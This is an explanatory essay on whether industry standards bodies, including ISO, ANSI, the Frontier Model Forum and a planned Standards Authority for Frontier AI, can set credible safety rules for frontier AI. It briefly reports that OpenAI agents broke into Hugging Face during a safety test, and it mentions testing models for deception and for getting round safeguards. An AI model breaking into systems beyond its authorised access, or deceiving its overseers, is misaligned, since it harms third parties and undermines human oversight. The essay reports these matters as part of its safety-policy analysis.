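# Can industry standards bodies write credible safety rules for frontier AI?

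## What industry standards bodies are and what makes a safety rule credible

An industry standards body is a private organisation in which firms, often together with engineers, academics, customers and officials, write technical rules for their trade. Such bodies wrote the specifications for USB plugs and Wi-Fi, and the fire codes that many American states enforce. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who studied standard-setting with advanced AI in mind, say these bodies' standards are one of the main sources of the safety measures that US law later makes compulsory. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Whether a body like this could write safety rules worth trusting depends a good deal on what kind of organisation it is, and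 the phrase "industry standards body" covers several kinds.

### Standards, laws, policies and certificates

A standard is a written specification of a product, test or procedure, meant for repeated use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, also require that the document be developed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts that narrow definition and contrasts it with a wider one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who count rules from any expert body, including informal groups of firms. Many of the leading AI developers' joint safety papers are standards under the wider definition, but none are under the narrow one.

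The word "standard" can also be confusing because lawyers use it for an open-ended requirement ("do not drive unreasonably fast") and call an exact one a "rule" ("do not go over 60"). Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously*, a long defence of private standards for AI, that technical standards are closer to rules in this sense.

Unlike a law, which binds everyone in its territory whether they agreed to it or not, a standard binds nobody until a contract, a membership or a law gives it force. For example, a legislature may refer to the standard in a statute, a large customer may require its suppliers to follow it, or a court may accept adherence as evidence that a firm took reasonable care.

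A company policy is weaker still, because the firm that wrote it can change it alone. AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities, are company policies. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a particular firm or product met a standard at the time of the assessment. For example, an auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. The certificate is only as credible as the standard and the auditor.

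### Four forms of private rule-maker

Four quite different organisations go by the name of industry standards body, or appear as examples when people argue about one.

| Form | Who may join | Who votes | Who pays | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consensus body (ISO, ASTM International, developers accredited by the American National Standards Institute) | Any interested party; at ISO, one national body per country | Committees, by general agreement under published procedures | Members, and buyers of the standards | None until a contract or law supplies it |
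| Consortium (Frontier Model Forum) | Firms that meet the group's own criteria | The member firms | The member firms | None beyond what members promise one another |
| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA, for American brokers) | Firms in the trade, which usually need membership to operate | A board, under a government agency | The member firms | Binding on members, with fines and expulsion |
| Licensed private verifier (proposed for AI) | Nobody joins; organisations apply for a licence | No vote: government sets goals, the verifier designs tests | Developers that buy verification | A pass can count in court, in insurance and in procurement |

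Consensus in the open bodies, as ISO and IEC define it, is general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important interest, reached after a real attempt to reconcile objections. It does not require unanimity. American bodies of this type must also keep a balance of interests on their committees and hear appeals. A consortium has no obligation to give outsiders any of these protections.

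Unlike either of these, a self-regulatory organisation has the power to punish. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, is a private non-profit that regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The licensed verifier is still mostly a proposal. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, describes "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) that would compete for government licences, test AI developers against publicly chosen goals, and lose their licences if they proved misleading or not independent. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea.

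Much of the argument over private rules for AI uses evidence about one kind of body to support claims about another. Mueller and Yoo list the Frontier Model Forum alongside ISO in their survey of AI standardisation, though they describe the Forum as a small alliance of leading laboratories. Hadfield and Freedman draw on railway associations, FINRA and the bodies that run internet addresses and protocols. The record of an open engineering body, or of a brokers' regulator overseen by a federal agency, is weak evidence of how a club of a few AI developers would behave. A comparison is useful only if the two bodies have similar membership, voting rules, funding and enforcement powers.

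### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the leading AI companies have to a joint rule-writer, though it does not claim to be a standards body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business associations. It is funded by its members' fees and does not lobby, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its three tasks are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information.

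A firm that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, a test made loose to let more firms in. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the six hold posts in policy or public affairs, and nobody on the board comes from outside the member firms. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next, which is very little compared with what any of these companies spends on a single model.

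The Forum has produced a fair amount for that money. Its publications range from an explainer on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in October 2023 to a technical report on advanced cyber risks in February 2026. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum also helps fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million venture with philanthropic donors. Among other projects, the fund paid for a test of whether models can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

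The annual report lists no audits of members and no penalties. But Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people with expertise in AI standards and found that papers from the Forum and similar groups often work much like formal standards. Interviewees said this overlap is one reason few companies adopt the formal ones. So a consortium that cannot bind anybody can still shape what firms treat as normal practice, without the open membership and appeals that formal bodies require.

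### Five tests of a credible safety rule

A safety rule is credible when it meets five conditions. It is strict enough for the risk. The firms it binds obey it. Someone independent of those firms checks that they do. The firms cannot easily weaken it once it becomes a burden. And the people who bear the risk find the rule acceptable.

A rule can meet some of these criteria and fail others. Suppose the ferry companies on a busy strait agree that no ship will carry more passengers than it has lifeboat seats. The limit is strict enough for the danger, and in ordinary weeks every captain follows it. But each company's own staff count the passengers, and the companies' committee can suspend the limit by a simple vote before a holiday weekend, when the ships are fullest. Passengers would probably accept the limit, but nobody has asked them, and they have never heard of the holiday vote. A newspaper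 could accurately report that the industry has a strict safety rule and mostly follows it, even though the rule is not independently checked, is easy to weaken, and has untested public support.

Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, argue that acceptance matters no less than the other four. They distinguish acceptance by the people who take part in writing or adopting a standard from acceptance by society at large, and hold that for AI the second matters at least as much as the first, because technical documents contain choices about values. A benchmark for bias implies some tolerable level of discrimination. Similarly, whoever sets the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous decides how much risk other people will run.

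The tests can also conflict. Mueller and Yoo observe that the procedures that make rule-makers accountable tend to slow them down, and that the people with the most expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. A committee of outsiders is easier to trust, but because it has less expertise, it is more likely to write a safety test that does not measure the danger.

### The case for private rules and the case against

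Legal scholars call it private ordering when private parties make and enforce rules in place of the state. The first argument for it in AI is that the people who have seen frontier models fail and tried to fix them mostly work for the developers. Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments can hire enough of them when salaries for new AI PhDs reach $800,000. Private bodies can also move sooner. European officials spent more than a year drafting an AI law on the assumption that each system would serve a single use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT gained a hundred million users in two months. Developers in any country can build to the same standard, whereas a law applies only within its jurisdiction. Private ordering also means the state does not have to pay for a large new agency.

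Dean Ball makes a more principled argument in *On Private Governance*, a Hyperdimensional essay where he also announces a consulting role with Fathom. He argues that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems properly, so the first rules will be wrong and need constant revision. In his view, a free society makes governments slow to change their rules because governments can imprison people. Private bodies have no such power, so they can be allowed to experiment.

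Standards bodies have less of a speed advantage over government than they appear to. Mueller and Yoo concede that these bodies recreate many of government's delays, because they must hear everyone and reconcile objections for the result to be legitimate. A consortium can skip those steps, but only by giving up that legitimacy.

Hadfield and Freedman argue that when AI companies govern themselves, the regulator and the regulated are the same people, and a firm that breaks the rules faces only damage to its reputation. The public, they argue, never gave these firms a mandate to decide how much risk, and what kind, society will accept in return for the technology. They also argue that visible self-regulation can reduce support for binding law while changing little.

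When critics warn of capture, in which firms control the rule-making process meant to restrain them, defenders can fairly reply that industry captures government agencies too. Mueller and Yoo insist on comparing private bodies with governments as they actually are. The defenders' reply on enforcement is weaker. They rely mainly on the threat of regulation, arguing that firms will write and keep strict rules to avoid harsher ones. But if Hadfield and Freedman are right about the politics, the threat does not last, because firms write a serious rule while legislators are alarmed, the rule calms the legislators, and the pressure to keep it strict fades.

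The two sides are partly answering different questions. Those who argue from expertise focus on who knows how to measure a danger, while those who argue from mandate focus on who may decide how much of it to tolerate. Hadfield and Freedman call these the technical gap and the democratic gap, and think markets can help close only the technical one. None of these authors wants to leave the industry entirely alone. Ball calls private governance a risk worth taking and asks for transparency rules and government oversight. Mueller and Yoo describe it as second-best and keep the state as a backstop. The dispute is over which jobs private bodies should have and how much power should back them.

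### Competing over the rules

Firms usually compete through moves, such as changing their prices, products or release dates. They can also engage in rule competition, where they compete over which rules apply and who writes or certifies them. Brennan and Buchanan (1985) explain the difference with poker in *The Reason of Rules*. Deciding whether to play stud or draw is a choice of rules, while deciding whether to fold or stay in for another card during a hand of stud is a move within those rules. An AI developer makes a move when it rushes its tests to release a model by Tuesday, and it competes over the rules when it argues for a shorter list of tests or switches to a more lenient certifier.

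The same book contains the standard argument for why firms might want a rule that restrains them all. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each receives 6; if neither does, each receives 1; if only one does, the defector receives 10 and the other nothing. The players could be two developers deciding whether to spend two months on safety tests. Whatever the rival does, a developer scores higher by skipping the tests (10 against 6, or 1 against 0), so both skip them and end up with 1. A rule that requires testing would raise both to 6. But each firm could gain 4 by quietly breaking the rule while the other kept it, so somebody has to enforce it. The example also counts only the effects on the players, and most of the people at risk in AI safety are not players.

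Not every rule has this problem to the same degree. Brennan and Buchanan offer the rule of the road as a contrast. It works largely by letting each driver predict what the others will do, so almost any rule is better than none. Many of the best-known successes of private standards are closer to that case. Railways wanted a common time and gauge, and computer makers wanted their machines to connect. Roberts and Ziosi divide standards the same way, noting that firms adopt specifications for connecting things with little prompting, while standards that limit harm to others typically need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. Safety rules for frontier AI fall mostly in the second group, so the history of the internet is a weaker precedent for them than its admirers suppose.

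Competition between standards bodies can improve their rules. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers grew tired of the slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and set up the World Wide Web Consortium, which Mueller and Yoo credit with much of the web's rapid standardisation. A bad specification would have hurt the developers choosing between the two bodies, because their browsers would not have worked. But a weak test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may not affect the AI developer for years, and may then harm strangers. Mueller and Yoo accept that firms might drift towards lenient bodies, but expect public anger to hold them back. According to an essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), Buchanan criticised as naive the belief that markets can produce their own rules through evolutionary selection.

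He placed more hope in agreements made before the players know how they will fare. King explains in *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the 1985 book, that people agree more easily on a rule that is good for everybody when they cannot tell how it will affect their own position, and that consent becomes harder to get once they can predict who will lose. A developer that has already run the proposed test on its next model knows whether the model will pass.

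## The standards body that AI companies are planning

SAFA grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI that would work under federal oversight, like FINRA, the brokers' regulator. He argued that commercial and geopolitical rivalry had pushed the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it.

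The proposal was well timed. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the government's improvised response "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). After seeing a rival's product withdrawn for weeks, a developer might reasonably prefer a fixed test with a known deadline, even if the test is demanding.

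### How Hassabis's body would work

The body would first choose benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". The same scores would apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer let others download them. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Developers would hand over each new frontier model for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyber attacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security. The body would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff and keep their systems secure.

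Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months to begin with, and dropping any that have become too easy for models. At first the body would write its tests in consultation with developers, who could then try them on their own next models beforehand. Later it would have enough expertise to write its own tests and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them.

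Most of the money would come from industry, because skilled researchers and large-scale testing are expensive. In the essay, Hassabis describes a board that includes independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The plan he gave Axios went further and gave independents a majority of the seats, which is important because the body's members would fund it.

Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum has no power to require such tests or to coordinate a slowdown.

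Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but insisted on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. He named no date in that remark, but without dates, developers who dislike the prospect of compulsory testing could keep delaying it by saying that the tests need more work.

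The 30-day provision also wouldn't guarantee testers a month with the model. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", so a developer could deliver its model two days before launch and still comply. While the scheme remained voluntary, the developer could launch the model even after a bad result.

### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for tougher oversight a month earlier, in an essay of 10 June. He compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American aviation. Developers would have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release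 of a model that failed.

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would agree on standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI technology available to the countries and companies that follow its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Executives discussed his idea with heads of government at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman then set it out in the Financial Times. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

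The three designs differ most in what happens to a developer that refuses to cooperate. Under Amodei's design, the government could block the developer's release as soon as the agency begins work. Under Hassabis's, the developer would at first face embarrassment at most, and would lose access to the American market only later. Altman's would withhold access to frontier models and to markets. Withholding models would work well against a country that has none of its own, but it would have little effect on the companies that build them, whose models most need testing.

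Hassabis's design had the advantage of speed. He told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year, and a new federal agency with power over releases could hardly have been ready by then. His rivals also welcomed the proposal. Altman called it thoughtful, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it excellent. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. But this praise commits them to little. Clark was praising the general idea that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards, which leaves open who should have the final say.

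Brookings, a Washington think tank, advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer of a common standards process if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. The companies' current plan for SAFA meets neither condition.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

The White House had been wary of AI oversight well before Hassabis wrote. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May for an order on reviewing frontier models, saying he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed, without a ceremony, a version that made the reviews voluntary.

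For a few weeks in the summer, a standards body under federal oversight looked possible. Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI that, like FINRA, would sit under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Kahn's summary of that report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the idea and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

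Officials drafted an executive order, but it failed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. Congress was also moving slowly, with midterm elections due in November.

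The companies acted on the suggestion. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had started with Hassabis, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. In a policy statement, OpenAI commits to building a voluntary effort "with or without government support". It also asks Congress for mandatory safety rules and backs four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. So at least one of SAFA's founders presents the body as a stopgap and wants binding law as well.

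Most of what outsiders know about SAFA, including its name, comes from one article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which The Information published on 24 September. In it, unnamed people familiar with the plan described a body without government oversight that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There is no confirmed report that it has launched.

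The companies cite FINRA as their model, but SAFA as reported has no statute or federal agency behind it. It therefore most resembles a consortium that aims to act as a self-regulatory organisation.

### What SAFA would do, and what is undecided

According to 李, a working group from the three companies has given SAFA four jobs. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before developers deploy them, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, and set the qualifications for independent auditors.

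Incident reporting may be the easiest of these to agree on, since each developer gains from hearing about the others' accidents and reporting doesn't delay releases. In July, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. Altman said in September that accidents were unavoidable and that the industry should report them openly. It is harder to predict whether his competitors and OpenAI's lawyers will be as open after the next accident.

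Turning companies' existing promises into benchmarks is useful but modest. Suppose a developer has promised to apply "strong safeguards" before it releases a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. SAFA could define which safeguards count as strong and how an auditor should test them, so that auditors could check whether the developer kept its promise. But the benchmarks would be based on what each company was already willing to promise. A danger that none of them has addressed would need a new rule, and somebody would have to persuade the companies to accept it.

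The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise and money for increasingly complex systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. Some members of the working group want further tests in addition to CAISI's, but it is still unclear how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA does no testing, it will depend on auditors and on what developers show them.

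Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. 李 reports that the planners do not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round, though their models could come under the standards once they reach the threshold. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should answer for its own products. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel". The threshold will be contentious wherever the companies set it, because a low one would make small developers pay for assessments designed by their largest competitors, while a high one could let a dangerous model from a company outside the founding three reach the public without an assessment.

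The companies have not announced what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. Penalties could range from a private warning to public naming or expulsion. Expulsion would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

The search for SAFA's leaders is further along than its rules. Candidates for the senior posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group has also considered Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as scientific advisers. The companies had reportedly not yet approached everyone on the list. People who have served presidents of both parties could give SAFA back some of the standing it lost along with its federal overseer.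 But their reputations may not protect it against conflicts of interest. Christiano, for example, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and SAFA would be setting standards for OpenAI.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the plan. The person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by creating an institution that does not necessarily solve the problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have helped set up an industry body before, as founders of the Forum.

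### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The six companies are the three planning SAFA, plus Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

Each company agreed to four layers of control. First, it will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. This layer includes making sure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also check them. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the other three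 layers and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

In early December officials and the companies set deadlines for some of these steps, according to a White House statement carried by CNA. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls into effect by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

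Auditors would do different work under the accord than under SAFA, although the two plans are easy to confuse. The accord's signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do.

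Two developers might both worry about models that help people make pathogens. The first stops a release when its model gives useful help to a biology student. The second stops a release only when its model gives useful help to an experienced virologist, for whom most models are of little use. Both developers run their tests carefully and follow the results. Under the accord, both auditors can truthfully report that the controls operate as intended, although the second developer might release a model that the first would hold back. Under a common standard, one threshold would apply to both, and the second developer would fail its audit unless it tightened its test.

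Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, which probably explains how Zuckerberg could sign it while rejecting joint standards. The accord could still lead to common standards, because the signatories have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they accept that it may one day make sense to turn the four steps into law. The first indication will be the "minimum internal standards" due in January, a month after the auditors are due. That phrase might mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one that each company sets for itself.

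### The plan against the five tests

The accord at least has deadlines. SAFA has not published a charter or draft standard, so any score on several of the five tests for a credible safety rule is provisional.

| Test | What is known about SAFA | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enough for the risk | No draft standard; part of the work starts from developers' existing promises | Too early to judge |
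| Obeyed | Three willing founders; no announced penalties; Meta opposed to joint standards | Too early to judge |
| Independently checked | Qualifications for outside auditors planned; own testing undecided | Partly met, on paper |
| Hard for the firms to weaken | No government overseer; board and voting rules unknown | Not met |
| Acceptable to those who bear the risk | No reported role for the public | Not met |

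Independent checking is the plan's best feature, because a shared list of qualified auditors would stop a developer from hiring a plainly unfit one. Hassabis's original design was stronger because its standards body would eventually write its own secret tests.

SAFA looks weakest on the fourth test. In the July design, a federal overseer and a majority of independent directors would have made it harder for a company to weaken a rule that complicated an upcoming launch. The plan no longer includes the overseer, and no report mentions who will sit on the board. The companies could fix much of this without Washington's help. For example, they could write the independent majority into the charter and require public notice and a waiting period before anyone relaxes a standard. Until they publish such terms, it is safest to assume that the three firms can change the rules they create.

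The loss of government oversight matters less for public acceptance than it might appear to, because Hassabis's design also gave the public little role. He writes that technologists alone should not settle the economic and philosophical questions that advanced AI will raise, but he is referring only to what comes after the technical problems. His board has places for experts, industry, government and open-source developers, but none for the public at large. Yet setting a danger threshold is also a choice about values. Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded binding international rules in place of voluntary industry standards, and 21 countries and the European Union called in September for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan notes. Most of the people SAFA's thresholds would affect live outside the United States, and neither they nor their governments have any reported role in setting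 them.

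## How a committee agrees on a rule

SAFA's founders have not answered questions about votes and seats that older standards bodies settled long ago. The answers matter because the same set of opinions can lead to a strict rule under one procedure and a weak one under another.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC share a rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026). Suppose Britain's national standards body wants an international standard for testing whether an AI model can help with cyber attacks. It sends a proposal to the relevant committee, whose national bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The project begins if two-thirds of those voting approve and enough of the countries in favour nominate experts to do the work (at least four or five, depending on the committee's size). A no vote counts only if the country gives a reason.

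A working group of these experts writes the first draft. They sit as individuals and do not represent the countries that appointed them. Once they agree, the draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comments. The committee has to answer every comment and keeps redrafting until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus.

The chair has a lot of discretion in making that judgement. When somebody keeps objecting, the committee's leaders first decide whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If they decide it doesn't, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can then appeal. Experts who consider a test worthless therefore have a right to be heard, but the chair decides how much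 weight to give their opinion.

Next, every national body has 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. According to ISO, each country's vote is based on comments from interested parties there, so a company or a charity contributes mainly through its own national body. If the committee makes technical changes after this ballot, the new text usually goes to a final six-week vote, in which countries can accept or reject it but not amend it.

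The standard periods for comments and votes add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for writing. ISO's central office cancels a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to a year. Hassabis wants to revise AI safety tests about every three months, and ISO's main ballot alone takes nearly that long. ISO has a quicker kind of document, the Publicly Available Specification, which a committee can start by simple majority vote when the market urgently needs one.

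### The American limit on any one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits other organisations to write standards and approves the results as American National Standards. Under its *Essential Requirements*, most recently ANSI (2025), anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and an accredited organisation cannot reserve committee votes for its own members. The organisation must announce each project, open the draft to public comment and tell every objector in writing what it did about the objection and why. Unresolved objections go back to the committee, whose members may then change their votes.

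ANSI lets each standards developer define consensus. Its example is a vote in which more than half of the committee takes part and at least two-thirds of those voting approve. An objector who loses can appeal, but ANSI guarantees appeals only on procedure. Someone who thinks a safety test is too lenient can complain that the committee ignored the evidence, but has no guaranteed appeal if the committee considered the evidence and weighed it badly.

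ANSI also has a balance rule, under which no single interest category should hold a majority of the committee, or more than one-third for safety standards. Standards developers must consider at least three categories (producers, users and people with a general interest) and may add others, such as labour, insurers, testing laboratories or the directly affected public. A consultant normally counts under the client's interest category.

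The one-third limit is flexible. ANSI describes it as the "historical" criterion. A committee that exceeds it must try to recruit the missing interests, unless ANSI has approved a different formula. Nobody has to test for domination until an interested party complains in writing. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

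In frontier AI, people would argue over the categories. Microsoft builds its own models and also sells access to OpenAI's, so it could plausibly claim to be either a producer or a user. ANSI forbids categories invented to get round the balance rule, but somebody would still have to decide where Microsoft belongs, and that decision could move several votes.

Balanced committees are also slow. O'Keefe and colleagues would like a dedicated AI safety body to have ANSI accreditation, for credibility, and to start and update standards very rapidly, but they acknowledge that due process could cause delays. For example, a committee from industry, labour and professional societies began work on ANSI Z10, an American standard for managing workplace safety, in 1999, and the draft reached public review in 2004, according to ISHN's *Critique ANSI's proposed safety and health standard* (2004). Much of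 the disagreement was about money. Large companies already paid for safety training and small ones feared the cost, while some business representatives saw the project as a "consultant's full-employment act", according to ISHN's *ANSI safety health program standard effort keeps rolling*. There was even more disagreement about whether to require outside audits.

### How the voting rule changes the answer

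Suppose three AI developers are deciding how many weeks of testing a model needs before release. Aster prefers 1 week, Birch 4 and Cedar 8. The current rule requires none. Each developer dislikes deviations from its preference equally in both directions, so Aster finds 2 weeks as bad as no testing.

If all three must agree, the rule cannot exceed 2 weeks, because Aster would prefer the present rule to anything longer. If a simple majority is enough, the committee will settle on 4 weeks, because Birch and Cedar will vote against anything shorter, and Birch and Aster will vote against anything longer.

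The majority result assumes that members can propose amendments. If they can only accept or reject a draft, writing the draft can give a member more influence than voting does. Suppose Cedar writes the draft and proposes 7 weeks. Birch votes yes because 7 weeks is three weeks from what it wants, while the present rule is four weeks away, and the draft passes.

If two members of the public join, each preferring 12 weeks, the middle member of the five is Cedar, so a majority chooses 8. Under unanimity the limit stays at 2 because Aster can still refuse. Public seats cannot make the rule stricter while every firm has a veto.

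On a committee of three firms, any one firm can block a rule under ISO's thresholds, because its vote is a third of the total and ISO allows no more than a quarter to be negative. ANSI's example requires two-thirds approval, so two firms can pass a rule without the third.

| Who votes | Unanimity | Simple majority with amendments | ISO's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster, Birch, Cedar | At most 2 weeks | 4 weeks | At most 2 weeks |
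| The same, plus two public members | At most 2 weeks | 8 weeks | At most 8 weeks |

ANSI's limit for safety standards would change the committee more drastically. If the three firms may hold only a third of the seats, the committee needs at least six outsiders. Those six would hold two-thirds of the votes, so they could impose 12 weeks of testing without any developer's consent.

But a voluntary body cannot make Aster stay. Suppose the committee votes for 8 weeks and Aster resigns. If Birch and Cedar refuse to delay their own models while a rival skips the tests, the rule collapses and every firm returns to 0 weeks. The members can foresee this, so they offer Aster a 2-week rule to keep it in, which gives Aster back its veto. If Birch and Cedar carry on without Aster, the rule survives but does not cover Aster, which may be the developer that most needs testing. Birch may soon leave too,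 because it already finds 8 weeks no better than 0 and now has a competitor that can release models 8 weeks sooner. The committee's votes can overrule a firm only if leaving would hurt that firm. Zuckerberg's rejection of joint standards suggests that Meta expects to lose little by staying outside SAFA.

The threat of exit is also the best argument for unanimity. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites work by the economists Maggi and Morelli showing that unanimity can be the best voting rule when no outside party can enforce an agreement. A rule that every member must approve is weak, but the members have a reason to keep it.

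### Delay as a way of winning

Members can also get their way by objecting until everyone else gives up. Farrell and Simcoe, who published a later version of their paper in 2012, model this as a war of attrition. Two firms each propose a technology for a common standard, and each knows the quality of only its own proposal. Neither can pay the other to give in, and they cannot blend the designs. They argue until one concedes, and neither earns anything in the meantime.

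The winner then receives W times the quality of the chosen proposal and the loser receives L times that quality, where W is larger than L. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L. If winning is worth twice as much as losing, v is 1. A firm with a good proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out for longer and the better proposal wins. Holding out delays agreement, and the delay grows as v rises.

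Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the weaker proposal has quality q. Farrell and Simcoe's formula then implies that a share (1 − q²)^v of the standard's value is left after the argument. If q is 0.5, 75% of the value is left when winning is worth twice as much as losing, but only 42% when it is worth four times as much. More patient firms do no better, because they argue for longer.

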